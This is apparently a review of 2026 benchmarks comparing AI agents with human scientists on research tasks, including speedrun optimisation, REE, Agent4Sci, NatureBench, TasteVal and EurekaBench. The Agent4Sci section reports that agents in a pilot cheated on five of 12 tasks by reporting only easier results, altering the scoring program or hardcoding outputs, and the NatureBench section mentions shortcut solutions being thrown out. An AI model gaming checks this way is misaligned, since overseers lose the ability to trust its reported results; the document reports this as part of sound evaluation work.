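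The strongest evidence against an early plateau comes from a larger experiment in August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. The company ran 18 models on the optimizer track without internet access, starting from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The best result people had claimed by then was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 3,010 steps in the first 24 hours and 2,726 after 8.7 days, which closed 82% of the gap to the human claim. It gained about as much in the last week or so as on the first day. Its progress slowed, but further reductions are presumably harder for people to find too. GPT-5.5, one of the two best models in METR's test, closed 8% of the gap in just over a day.

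Most of the models came up with similar ideas, all close to methods in the literature. The best models stood out for how they ran experiments, a skill that TasteVal tests directly. They reran experiments with borderline results before dropping an idea, and they retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed. Grok 4.5, by contrast, twice gave up on a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. These differences may explain why the better models gained more from extra days.

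The 82% slightly overstates Fable 5's performance. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising, which is a form of best-of-k. Two runs of the same model typically ended the first day 54 steps apart. The company published no dollar costs, so the result can't be placed on METR's chart. Prime Intellect also cites a less favourable test by the company Intology, in which agents given about 2.7 days recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

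In October 2026 one person made a larger improvement than any of these. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the main record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. Brunborg used the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle during training, to build a table of which words tend to follow each short sequence in the training text. The model receives the most likely next words as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This 83% cut was slightly larger than the combined cut from all the earlier records since January 2025.

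At METR's price of $2,500 for each successive 1%, an improvement of that size would have cost about $440,000. It almost certainly cost far less, so a steady price per 1% poorly predicts what people can do when someone finds a new approach. METR had warned that its method works badly when progress comes in jumps. The human curve in its chart describes the usual small improvements, and agents were already competitive with people on those at low budgets. None of the agents in METR's or Prime Intellect's experiments produced an idea that improved the result this much, though we can't tell from the name on a record how much an AI tool helped.

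## REE and NatureBench: improving on published scientific methods

On the speedrun, agents competed with people to improve a program for training language models. Scientists in other fields also depend on programs with measurable results, such as one that forecasts how much carbon a forest will hold. Two tests from 2026, REE and NatureBench, compared agents' solutions to such problems with the methods scientists have developed. The best agent in REE beat the expert solution on 86% of problems, while the best agent in NatureBench clearly beat the published result on only 17.8%.

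### REE

*REE* (Research Entrance Exam; Xuan, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that agents can outdo experts' methods on verifiable tasks outside AI research. It contains 100 problems from active research in 23 domains, reviewed by experts in each field. An agent starts with a working program and has up to 12 hours to improve it. Xuan calls the problems open-ended because the agent may choose its own method, but they are still verifiable because a program scores the result.

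The agent can test its changes on development data, but its final score comes from a separate set of hidden cases, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding* (2026). This limits what an agent can gain by fitting its program too closely to the data it has seen.

REE converts all results to a common scale because one problem may call for a lower error and another for a higher share of correct answers. The agent wins on a problem if its final program scores higher on this scale than the expert solution.

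*OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering, uses a scale like RE-Bench's, with the starting program at 0 and a target at 1. A score of 0.75 on such a scale doesn't mean an agent is three-quarters as capable as a person, because the last gains may be much harder to make than the first. Counting wins, as REE does, avoids this problem but gives a narrow win the same weight as a large one.

Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86 problems, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81, GLM-5.3 on 67 and Grok 4.7 on 61. Each agent had only one run per problem, so the five-problem difference between the top two is weak evidence that Claude is better. Claude's lead over the expert solutions is more secure, because it won by more than five points on 72 problems and would still have a clear majority if all its narrower wins were luck.

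Both leading agents outperformed the expert solutions within two hours on average. Their best programs mostly adapted or combined methods known in the field, as most of the agents' improvements to the speedrun did.

### A worked problem: predicting voltages in a power grid

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a similar test, Agent4Sci, in *Automating ML for Science*. They gave agents the best published models for 20 scientific benchmarks, along with the papers, code and training data. Each agent had 12 hours and eight H200 GPUs to improve a model.

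In PFDelta, one of the 20, the model has to predict the voltages across an electricity grid. By physical law, the power entering each point in the grid must equal the power leaving it. The score is the average mismatch between the two in the model's predictions, so lower is better.

1. The published model learned by copying correct solutions. Its average error was 0.39.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 added a penalty for breaking the power balance to the training objective, so that training would directly reduce the quantity being scored.
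3. It also gave more weight to copying the correct solutions and changed how the size of the training steps varied over time.
4. The new model's error was 0.14, a reduction of about 64%.

A machine-learning engineer would recognise all of these changes. Zhong and colleagues then gave the agent written instructions to read the scientific literature, try bolder ideas and check every hour whether it was just adjusting settings. This time the agent noticed that it could check the power balance using physics alone, without correct solutions to copy. It made the balance the main training objective and used the model's prediction as the starting point for a conventional calculation. The error fell to 0.04.

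Under the first set of instructions, which asked only for a better score, at least one of the four agents improved on the published model in every benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average improvement of 10.4% and a median under 6%. More than half of the average improvement came from PFDelta and one other benchmark. The bolder instructions raised its average to 20.1%, so the original result understated what the model could do.

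Agents can also raise their scores by cheating. In a pilot study, they did so on five of 12 tasks, for example by reporting results for only the easier part of the test, changing the scoring program or writing the final outputs directly into their code. For the main experiment, Zhong and colleagues kept the test data out of the agents' reach and had other agents inspect the work. They found no cheating in those runs.

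### NatureBench

The agents in *NatureBench* (2026) had much less to work with. The benchmark contains 90 tasks from papers published in *Nature*-family journals between 2022 and 2025, in areas such as protein biology, molecular design and physical modelling. The researchers kept only papers that claimed the best result so far on a problem that a program can score, and they removed everything that would reveal the paper's method. Agents received the data and a description of the task. They had four hours, at most one GPU and no web search.

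The test measures the gap between the agent's result, *m*, and the published one, *m*<sub>pub</sub>:

*g* = (*m* − *m*<sub>pub</sub>) / |*m*<sub>pub</sub>|

The sign is reversed when lower is better. An agent matches or beats the paper if *g* is at least zero, but the headline figure includes only tasks where *g* is above 0.1, an improvement of more than 10%. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, exceeded 0.1 on 16 tasks (17.8%) and at least matched the paper on 43 (47.8%).

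On some tasks, even a perfect result would miss the 10% threshold and so not count as surpassing the paper. Many scientific metrics have a maximum of 1, so a score of 0.95 can improve by only about 5%. Claude's median gap was −0.007, so its typical result was less than 1% worse than the published one.

Unlike the agents in REE, those in NatureBench could submit solutions repeatedly and see how each one scored on the final test, so they could tune their programs to it. A model judge threw out solutions that relied on shortcuts, including 13 from GPT-5.5, but ordinary tuning may still have raised the scores a little.

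Agents often succeeded by turning a scientific problem into a standard prediction problem, in which a program learns from examples with known answers. This approach accounted for 45.5% of valid successes in the ten configurations the researchers analysed. The most common cause of failure was a poor choice of method (45.1%), followed by too little computing (24.4%).

### Why the results differ

The two tests' different definitions of success account for 30 of the 68 percentage points between 86% and 17.8%. Any win over the expert solution counts as success in REE, so the fairer comparison for its 86% is the 47.8% of NatureBench tasks on which Claude at least matched the paper.

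Newer models probably explain a large part of what remains. On NatureBench, moving up one version within the same family of models raised the share of tasks matched by 11 to 20 points:

| Older model | Share matched | Newer model | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.7% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8% | GPT-5.5 | 44.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 28.9% | GLM-5.2 | 41.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 13.3% | MiniMax-M3 | 33.3% |

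REE's leading agents are more than one version newer than these. The closest models across the two tests are GLM-5.2, which matched the paper on 41% of NatureBench's tasks, and GLM-5.3, which beat the expert on 67% of REE's. That rise is larger than any in the table, which suggests that REE is also somewhat easier than NatureBench.

Recent models don't always beat published work either. GPT-6.1 Sol beat REE's expert solutions on 81% of problems, but it averaged 0.399 on the reimplementation tasks in *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design in physics, where the published baseline scores 0.5. The average includes zeros for invalid solutions, but most submissions on these tasks fell below the baseline.

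The starting program matters too. Claude Opus 4.6 took both NatureBench and Agent4Sci, so comparing its results keeps the model the same.

| | NatureBench | Agent4Sci |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Task description and data | Best published model and its code |
| Time limit | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| Computing | At most one GPU | Eight H200 GPUs |
| Tasks or benchmarks where Claude Opus 4.6 at least matched the published result | 37% | 90% |
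| Those where it improved on the result by more than 10% | 12% | 25% |

Agent4Sci is an extreme case, because its agents start with the best published model and only have to improve it slightly. They also had at least 24 times as much GPU time as agents in NatureBench, so the starting program can't fully explain their results. REE falls between Agent4Sci and NatureBench, because its agents start with a program that works but isn't the expert solution. REE's longer time limit probably matters less, since the leading agents passed the experts within two hours on average.

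Giving an agent the published method doesn't seem to be enough for it to match the published result. While checking the NatureBench tasks, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the original papers and told it to reproduce their methods. It came within 5% of the published result, or did better, on only 30 of the 90 tasks. The researchers attribute the failures to limits on time and computing and to the agent's ability. A scientist trying to rebuild a method from a paper in four hours might well fail too.

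### ASI-Bench: how much guidance agents need

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of guidance more directly in *ASI-Bench*. They set the same 60 research tasks, from 11 scientific domains, with different amounts of help, while keeping the data, required outputs and scoring the same.

In one task, the agent receives measurements of a system that changes over space and time and must predict its behaviour. With full guidance, it gets the system's governing equation and a procedure for solving it. At the next level, it gets only the type of equation to use and suitable numerical methods. After that, it gets just the goal and the data, and must work out the equation itself. The last version adds plausible but irrelevant information.

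| What the agent receives | Average of 18 configurations | GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 50.91 | 71.78 |
| Method only | 29.10 | 49.57 |
| Goal and data only | 26.62 | 51.60 |
| Goal, data and irrelevant information | 26.99 | 50.41 |

The average score fell by almost half, from 50.91 when agents had a detailed procedure to 26.62 when they had to choose the method themselves. About 90% of that fall came when agents lost the detailed procedure but were still told the method. Having to choose the method lowered the average by only another 2.5 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher without being told which method to use. Zhou and colleagues reasonably conclude that the main difficulty is turning a method into a complete working procedure.

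Some of the fall may also come from the scoring. The full instructions lead an agent towards the reference solution, and an agent without them may lose marks for different but defensible choices. This is less of a concern in tasks like the one above, where a prediction can be compared with what the system did.

These results help explain how agents can do so well in REE. A working program contains a complete procedure, including the small decisions that a description of a method leaves out. The agent can change one part, run the program and see whether the score improves. In ASI-Bench's harder versions, as in NatureBench, it has to build the procedure first. But ASI-Bench has no scores for scientists at each level of guidance, so it doesn't show whether they would lose fewer points than agents do with less guidance.

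### What it means to beat a published method

The human results in these tests also differ in strength. NatureBench includes only papers that claimed a record and uses their reported scores, with no limit on the time or computing behind them. REE runs an established expert solution under conditions comparable to the agent's, which makes the comparison between the expert's program and the agent's fairer. But the experts didn't have the agent's 12-hour limit, and an established method isn't necessarily the best one available.

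Some published results are easy to beat. One task in Mars-Bench, another part of Agent4Sci, is to find cone-shaped landforms in images of Mars. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the score from 16.5 to 30.4 by replacing the original object detector with another well-known one. This was a good choice, but a specialist might have made the same one after an afternoon of comparing detectors.

An agent has the published result as a target and can spend all its time on the score, whereas the scientists who developed the method weren't trying to get the highest possible score in 12 hours. The same caution applies to *EurekaBench* (2026), which uses scientists' current progress on each problem as its human reference.

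People also do much of the work before an agent starts. Zhong and colleagues looked at 497 papers from one conference track and found only ten benchmarks that suited their test. They then had to reproduce the published results and, for three of their 20 benchmarks, add training code that the original release lacked. An agent that can improve a model after this preparation may still struggle with the untidy files a scientist would normally start with.

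Even so, the wins in REE suggest that a scientist with a working program, suitable data and a reliable way to score the results can often get a better program from an agent in less than a day. Scientists might also be able to do this themselves in that time, since most of the experts' attempts in RE-Bench improved on working code within eight hours. Agent4Sci has no matched human attempts, so its results can't show whether specialists with the same code, 12 hours and eight GPUs would have improved the published models more than the agents did.

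## TasteVal: choosing which experiments to run

TasteVal, an October 2026 test of machine-learning research, had 24 human experts attempt the same tasks as the models, which Agent4Sci did not. The person or model being tested decides which experiments to run, and a separate agent writes and runs the code, so the test doesn't compare coding ability. TasteVal estimates that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best experts to get equally good results.

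### Research taste

Researchers can usually think of more experiments than they can run, and *research taste* is the judgement they use to choose among them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Every task in the test comes with a fixed problem, so it covers only the last two abilities, which the paper calls *experimental taste*. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) makes a similar distinction between strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it.

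Better taste in choosing experiments can substitute for computing power. If one researcher needs 20 training runs to find a good recipe and another needs ten, the second can get as much done as the first with half as many machines. Forecasters of AI progress therefore include taste in their models, and Jaffe and Sherburn put their own estimate of taste into two of these models.

### How the test works

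Jaffe and Sherburn keep TasteVal's eight tasks secret so that they don't end up in training data, but have published an example. In it, the researcher has about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The training script is fixed apart from a few settings. The score is the model's average loss on clean text in the nine languages, so lower is better.

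Every language counts equally, but the pool has only 12 million tokens in Zulu, against 1.47 billion in Mandarin. An equal share would be about 55 million tokens per language. Repeating the Zulu text four or five times to reach that share might help, or the model might learn little after the second pass. The researcher must also decide how strictly to filter out spam and cookie notices, since strict filtering would leave even less Zulu.

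Each experiment goes through the same steps:

1. The researcher describes the experiment in words. The first one in the published example is a baseline that gives every language an equal share, filters nothing and repeats the Zulu and Basque text as needed.
2. A monitoring model checks the description. It rejects any that dictate code or leave research decisions to the coding agent.
3. The coding agent, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, trains the model and reports the results without interpreting them.
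4. The researcher reads the report, which includes a score on a validation set, and decides what to try next.

The final score comes from a hidden test set. Researchers run one experiment at a time on a single H100 GPU, and an attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Idle time doesn't count towards the 40 hours, so researchers can think about the next experiment without using up GPU time.

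### The experts

At least two experts attempted each task. Jaffe and Sherburn paid the experts to prepare, and the experts directed the same coding agent as the models did. Unlike PaperArena's PhD candidates, they had no AI help with the work being tested, which here was designing experiments and interpreting results. The median expert worked for 67 hours, more than eight times as long as an RE-Bench attempt.

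The human reference is the best expert attempt on each task, while a model's result draws on six runs per task. A typical expert would fall below this reference, so it is a demanding standard for the models. It is also uncertain, because the best result from two or three people depends a lot on who they are.

The experts had some trouble with the format. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of their proposals per attempt, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, usually because a description left out details. Rejected proposals used no GPU time, and they became much rarer as the experts got used to the system, so they probably didn't lower the experts' scores much.

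### Two ways to measure an advantage

The *compute multiplier* compares how much GPU time two researchers need for the same result. Let *s* be the best score that both the expert and the model reached, and let *h*<sub>E</sub>(*s*) and *h*<sub>M</sub>(*s*) be the GPU hours each needed to get there. Then:

compute multiplier = *h*<sub>E</sub>(*s*) / *h*<sub>M</sub>(*s*)

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, so the experts could match its final result with about 7% of its computing.

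This comparison works poorly once a model passes the expert's best score, because it doesn't count anything the model achieves afterwards. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with a reference close to its own level (GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0) and then convert the result. If Opus 5.0's best runs were 1.5 times as efficient as the experts, and a newer model were twice as efficient as those runs, the newer model's multiplier would be 1.5 × 2 = 3. The figure for Opus 5.5 comes from such a conversion. The conversion rates differ up to ninefold between tasks, which adds to the uncertainty.

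The *performance multiplier* compares final scores after the full budget, whatever the route. With *s*<sub>M</sub> for the model's final score, *s*<sub>E</sub> for the best expert's and *s*<sub>0</sub> for that of a naive baseline:

performance multiplier = (*s*<sub>M</sub> − *s*<sub>0</sub>) / (*s*<sub>E</sub> − *s*<sub>0</sub>)

Suppose the naive baseline has a loss of 5.0, the best expert reaches 4.0 and the model reaches 3.9. The model improves on the baseline by 1.1 and the expert improves on it by 1.0, so the multiplier is 1.1.

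### Results

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The table gives a selection, with 95% intervals for the compute multiplier.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
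| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 (0.24–1.11) | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1. Fable 5.1 probably beats the experts too, but its interval goes down to 0.75, so it could be somewhat worse. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks.

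Opus 5.5 was also cheaper, costing an average of $282 per run, including GPU time, compared with $9,123 per expert attempt, most of it salary. On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plot scores against spending, it did better than the experts for less money throughout, so it has no finite expenditure horizon on those tasks.

TasteVal shows little sign of experts overtaking agents when both have more time, as they did with the agents of 2024 in RE-Bench. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the multipliers as if every attempt had ended earlier, and Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for any cut-off from 10 to 40 GPU hours. Newer models also make better use of the end of the budget. After the first 30 GPU hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs improved their chosen solution, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

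### Why one measure accelerated and the other didn't

Until late 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval: 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier has doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

Both can be true because research on a fixed problem has diminishing returns. In an invented example, suppose that every doubling of GPU time adds 0.1 to a researcher's score, and that the expert reaches a score of 1 after 40 hours. More efficient researchers would then do as follows:

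| Compute multiplier | GPU hours needed to match the expert | Score after 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.3 |

The researcher in the last row is eight times as efficient as the expert but ends up with a score only 30% higher.

TasteVal's real scores flatten in much the same way near the experts' level. From o1 to GPT-5, the compute multiplier less than doubled, while the performance multiplier more than doubled, from 0.22 to 0.53. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier grew 2.7-fold, but the performance multiplier rose by only 13%. So the models' efficiency began to grow faster at about the point where extra efficiency began to raise the final score less.

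The final scores may also have begun to improve slightly faster. The most likely turning point in the statistical test was again December 2025, but the change was small enough to be due to chance.

The right measure depends on the laboratory's goal. The compute multiplier suits a laboratory that wants to reach a known level of performance with as little compute as possible, and by that measure Opus 5.5 would save more than half the GPU time. If the laboratory will use its whole budget anyway and wants the best possible result, it would gain much less by switching from the best expert to Opus 5.5.

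The three-month doubling time is better supported than any single model's multiplier. An unusually easy or hard set of tasks would shift all the models' results up or down together and leave the trend much the same. The estimate also stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months when Jaffe and Sherburn varied their method, for example by comparing every model directly with the experts. However, it is based on less than ten months of model releases.

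### How people and models ran their experiments

The experts were more careful about noise. Two training runs with the same recipe give slightly different scores because each starts from different random numbers. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments to check for noise, so it was less protected against mistaking a lucky result for a real improvement. Prime Intellect found that the best models on the speedrun did repeat borderline experiments, so whether a model does this may depend on the task or on how much compute is left.

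The experts proposed 49 experiments per attempt, about twice as many as Opus 5.5's 24. The experts usually changed one thing at a time and cancelled runs that looked unpromising. Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment and seldom stopped one except for a bug. The most efficient models therefore won while working differently from the experts, and they might do even better if they adopted some of the experts' habits.

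More thinking between experiments seems to help. Jaffe and Sherburn built a scaffold that let Opus 5.0 sit idle only after it had written 200,000 tokens or its current experiment had finished. The model began writing down numerical predictions before seeing results, set conditions for abandoning an experiment and searched the literature more widely. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the interval around that estimate includes no improvement, and it cost 53% more.

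A researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts, given the task and the results so far. A crude forecast is that each score will be the same as the last one. Even a perfect forecaster would make some error, because training is partly random. The best models' error is about halfway between that minimum and the crude forecast's error. No people made the same predictions, so we don't know how experts would compare.

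Neither the experts nor the models came up with anything very new. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' chosen solutions by originality. Some followed an existing recipe, others combined known components, and a few changed a component's structure, but none contained a component that was new to the literature. Nor did any of the experts' solutions, of which 20% followed a recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% modified one. TasteVal therefore offers no evidence on whether people or models are more likely to find a new approach of the kind behind Brunborg's speedrun record.

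### How far the result extends

Using a separate coding agent doesn't seem to have distorted the comparison much. Opus 4.8's compute multiplier was 0.80 when it did its own coding and 0.84 with the separate agent.

The quick, reliable feedback is a bigger concern. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise, and the validation set closely resembles the hidden test. Researchers seldom get feedback this good. They often have to invent their own measure of progress and later find that it was misleading.

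To see how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation set on four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, even drops this large could be chance. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had worked with the scores visible and would presumably have done worse without them. Still, the result shows that the models' lead over the experts could depend on good feedback. Testing this would require experts to work under the same conditions.

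The experts are another source of uncertainty, which the published intervals leave out. Jaffe and Sherburn's range of 1.15 to 4.37 for Opus 5.5 allows for different tasks and different runs of the models but treats the experts' results as fixed. A stronger third or fourth expert on a few tasks could have lowered the multiplier. All eight tasks are also secret, which is a reasonable way to avoid contamination but means outsiders can't check how representative they are.

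The tasks are also small, with one GPU and one experiment at a time, while leading AI companies run many large experiments in parallel. People there may have to choose a whole batch of experiments before seeing any results, which could favour either human scientists or AI agents.

### Choosing the problem

The largest gap in TasteVal is that it doesn't test the first part of research taste, choosing a problem worth solving. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) describe its result as a doubling of AI's ability to "self-direct research", which is an overstatement because TasteVal gives every researcher the problem. Their own test, SnyderBench, separates choosing a problem from working on it.

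Hall and Myers asked 19 AI models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. PhD candidates and AI graders compared each proposal with a condensed version of a paper by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach more about something important.

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 did better than Snyder on design, but most still did worse on the value of the question. This fits TasteVal's finding that models have become good at planning research on a given problem, in a field where no program can score the result.

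The design result probably overstates the models' ability a little. Some of Snyder's papers are decades old, and methods have improved since. Snyder also had to carry out those studies with data that existed, whereas a model's proposal can rely on records that turn out to be incomplete. The result on questions is also weak, because the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. There may have been no clear standard for the models to meet.

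Two other tests of judgement favour people. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write research proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared them with what the same research communities published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, agents fell well short of people in both the papers they cited and the ideas they proposed. This method rewards a model for guessing what researchers will do next, so proposing a good question that nobody took up in 2026 would count against the model.

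In a test called TASTE, Anthropic asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, chance could move the model's score by about ten points either way, so the score is hard to distinguish from guessing but still below the researchers' level. The answer key records the researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out both proposals in each pair to see which would have taught more.

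## EurekaBench: predicting data and explaining it

TasteVal scores training recipes by their results, and REE scores programs the same way, so a researcher who finds a good solution by trial and error does as well as one who knows why it works. Scientists usually want to know why as well, so they know what to expect when conditions change. EurekaBench, a test from autumn 2026, scores prediction and explanation separately. Its two strongest agents predicted data almost as well as the human reference, but their explanations supported far fewer scientific conclusions than the reference's.

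### DiscoveryWorld: people and agents in the same simulated world

*DISCOVERYWORLD*, an earlier test by Jansen, Côté and colleagues (2024), drew the same distinction and also had people do the tasks. It is a text-based simulation of a colony on an imaginary planet, where a player can carry objects, use instruments and run experiments. It has 120 tasks on eight topics, at three levels of difficulty.

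In one task, the player must start a reactor by tuning it to the resonance frequency of a crystal. A good solution would go like this:

1. Measure several crystals of known frequency with each of the instruments available.
2. Notice that the frequency rises with the reading on one of them, the densitometer.
3. Fit a line to the measurements, which gives frequency = 96 × reading + 102.
4. Measure the crystal for the untuned reactor. If its reading were 5, the right frequency would be 582.

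A player could also try one frequency after another until the reactor starts. Jansen and colleagues therefore scored task completion separately from explanatory knowledge, which here means stating that the frequency depends on the densitometer reading and giving the formula.

Eleven scientists with a master's degree or PhD in a natural science took part, and between nine and eleven of them attempted each of the 16 normal and challenge tasks. On average they completed 66% of the tasks and earned 55% of the knowledge points. The knowledge score was lower partly because some of them resorted to brute force when they got stuck. The agents, all running GPT-4o, did much worse. At both the normal and challenge levels, the best completed 18% of the tasks and none earned more than 19% of the knowledge points.

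This comparison is close to matched, though people probably gained from practice, since most of them worked through nearly all the tasks while the agents began each one with no memory of the others. In two topics, people did better on the challenge version than on the normal one. The agents had the advantage of being able to jump straight to a place or object. Neither difference is likely to explain the 48-point gap.

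The overall agent scores are now badly out of date. *Evaluating agents for scientific discovery*, an April 2026 article from Ai2, which led the project, reports that some of the best agents complete about 20% of the harder tasks and people complete about 70%. But the agents it relies on were already about a year old.

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides newer scores for two of the eight topics. The paper reports results for GPT-5.4 in several scaffolds, including ReAct, a simple one in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and the team's own, also called EvoBelief. Reactor Lab is the crystal task above. In Plant Nutrients, the player must work out which combinations of soil nutrients let a seed grow. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed, then the share of knowledge points.

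| Task | GPT-5.4 with ReAct | GPT-5.4 with EvoBelief | Scientists in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Lab, normal | 0%, 0% | 83%, 79% | 60%, 36% |
| Reactor Lab, challenge | 0%, 0% | 58%, 63% | 33%, 25% |
| Plant Nutrients, normal | 42%, 17% | 75%, 75% | 100%, 64% |
| Plant Nutrients, challenge | 50%, 0% | 83%, 33% | 70%, 32% |

EvoBelief makes the model write down rival hypotheses and test them. Before the model can use a law to tune the reactor, the law has to predict the frequency of a crystal the model hasn't seen. With this routine, GPT-5.4 went from solving none of the Reactor Lab tasks to outscoring the scientists, so its earlier zeros reflect the scaffold as much as the model.

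The comparison with people is approximate, because the agents attempted 12 versions of each task while the scientists all played the same one. EvoBelief also has components for fitting laws to DiscoveryWorld's measurements, which suit these two topics, and Wang, Yuan and colleagues didn't test the other six. The Plant Nutrients scores are most useful for showing how far task completion can exceed understanding. On the challenge version, two other scaffolds completed 75% of the tasks but earned no knowledge points.

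ARIA, a British research funding agency, ran a similar test with invented laws of nature. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) put agents in five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden rules. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, but neither it nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three in ecology, physics or genetics. The scoring favored the agents because it used the best of three runs and did not penalize wrong rules. No people attempted the task.

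### How EurekaBench works

EurekaBench uses 26 problems from current research instead of invented ones. Ten are in neuroscience, seven are in astrophysics, and the rest are in plasma physics, computer science, geophysics and chemistry. For each problem, the agent receives background, an unexplained observation and a simulator for running experiments. It has four hours to find a *mechanism*, an account of what causes the observation. It submits a written description of the mechanism, code that turns it into predictions, and a log of its experiments.

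One problem concerns the floating ice shelves around Antarctica. The ice spreads under its own weight, at a speed that depends on how strongly it resists being stretched and squeezed. Glaciologists call this relationship the flow law. They can't measure it directly across a whole shelf, so they infer it from the ice's speed and thickness. An agent might proceed as follows:

1. Use the supplied software to write a program that calculates the speed and thickness of a simulated shelf from the forces on it.
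2. Propose a flow law, for example that the ice is equally stiff in every direction.
3. Run the program with this law and again with a rival, in which the stiffness depends on direction.
4. Find a measurement on which the two disagree and use it to choose between them.
5. Submit the better law with the evidence for it and code that makes predictions from it.

An agent could skip most of this and adjust the stiffness at each point on the map until the speeds match. The map might then reproduce today's flow almost perfectly. But it wouldn't explain why the ice is softer in one place than another, so it wouldn't help much in predicting how the shelf will flow once it has thinned or changed shape.

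Claude Fable 5.1 did compare rival laws. When it trained a model in which the ice's stiffness depends on the direction of flow, training stalled, and the agent traced the problem to places where the ice barely moves and so has no clear direction. It tested two fixes, and both worked, but it rejected one because that fix silently dropped terms from an equation. This was careful work, but EurekaBench's expert reviewers cite the log entry as an example of an unclear explanation, and another glaciologist would struggle to follow its shorthand.

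### Three measures and a combined score

EurekaBench's developers mark each submission in three ways:

- *Scientific constraints* are basic assumptions that researchers in the field accept. The agent doesn't have to prove them, but its mechanism mustn't contradict them.
- *Predictive accuracy* measures how well the code predicts the system's behaviour.
- *Scientific insight* is the share of a list of questions that a judge can answer from the mechanism. There are 306 questions in total, or about 12 per problem.

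The judges are two AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and they can use the same simulator as the agent. A judge may award an insight point only if it can trace the answer step by step from the parts of the mechanism. It may not rely on its own knowledge of the subject or accept a conclusion just because the agent states it.

A mechanism that breaks any scientific constraint gets a combined score of zero. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for an agent that attempts two problems. For simplicity, the combined score here is the unweighted average of the prediction and insight scores.

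| Invented example | Constraints | Prediction | Insight | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | All satisfied | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Problem B | One broken | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| Average | | 70% | 50% | 25% |

The agent's average combined score is far below both its prediction and its insight scores, because its better submission adds nothing to it. The rule is harsh but defensible, since a flow law could fit the data and still be useless to glaciologists if it created ice out of nothing.

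### Results

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 47.4% for predictive accuracy, compared with 48.8% for the human reference. On insight, Fable 5.1 scored 42.4% and GPT-6 Astra 29.4%, compared with 69.7% for the human reference. Fable 5.1 had the highest combined score of any agent, 29.8%, which was less than half the human reference's 63.7%.

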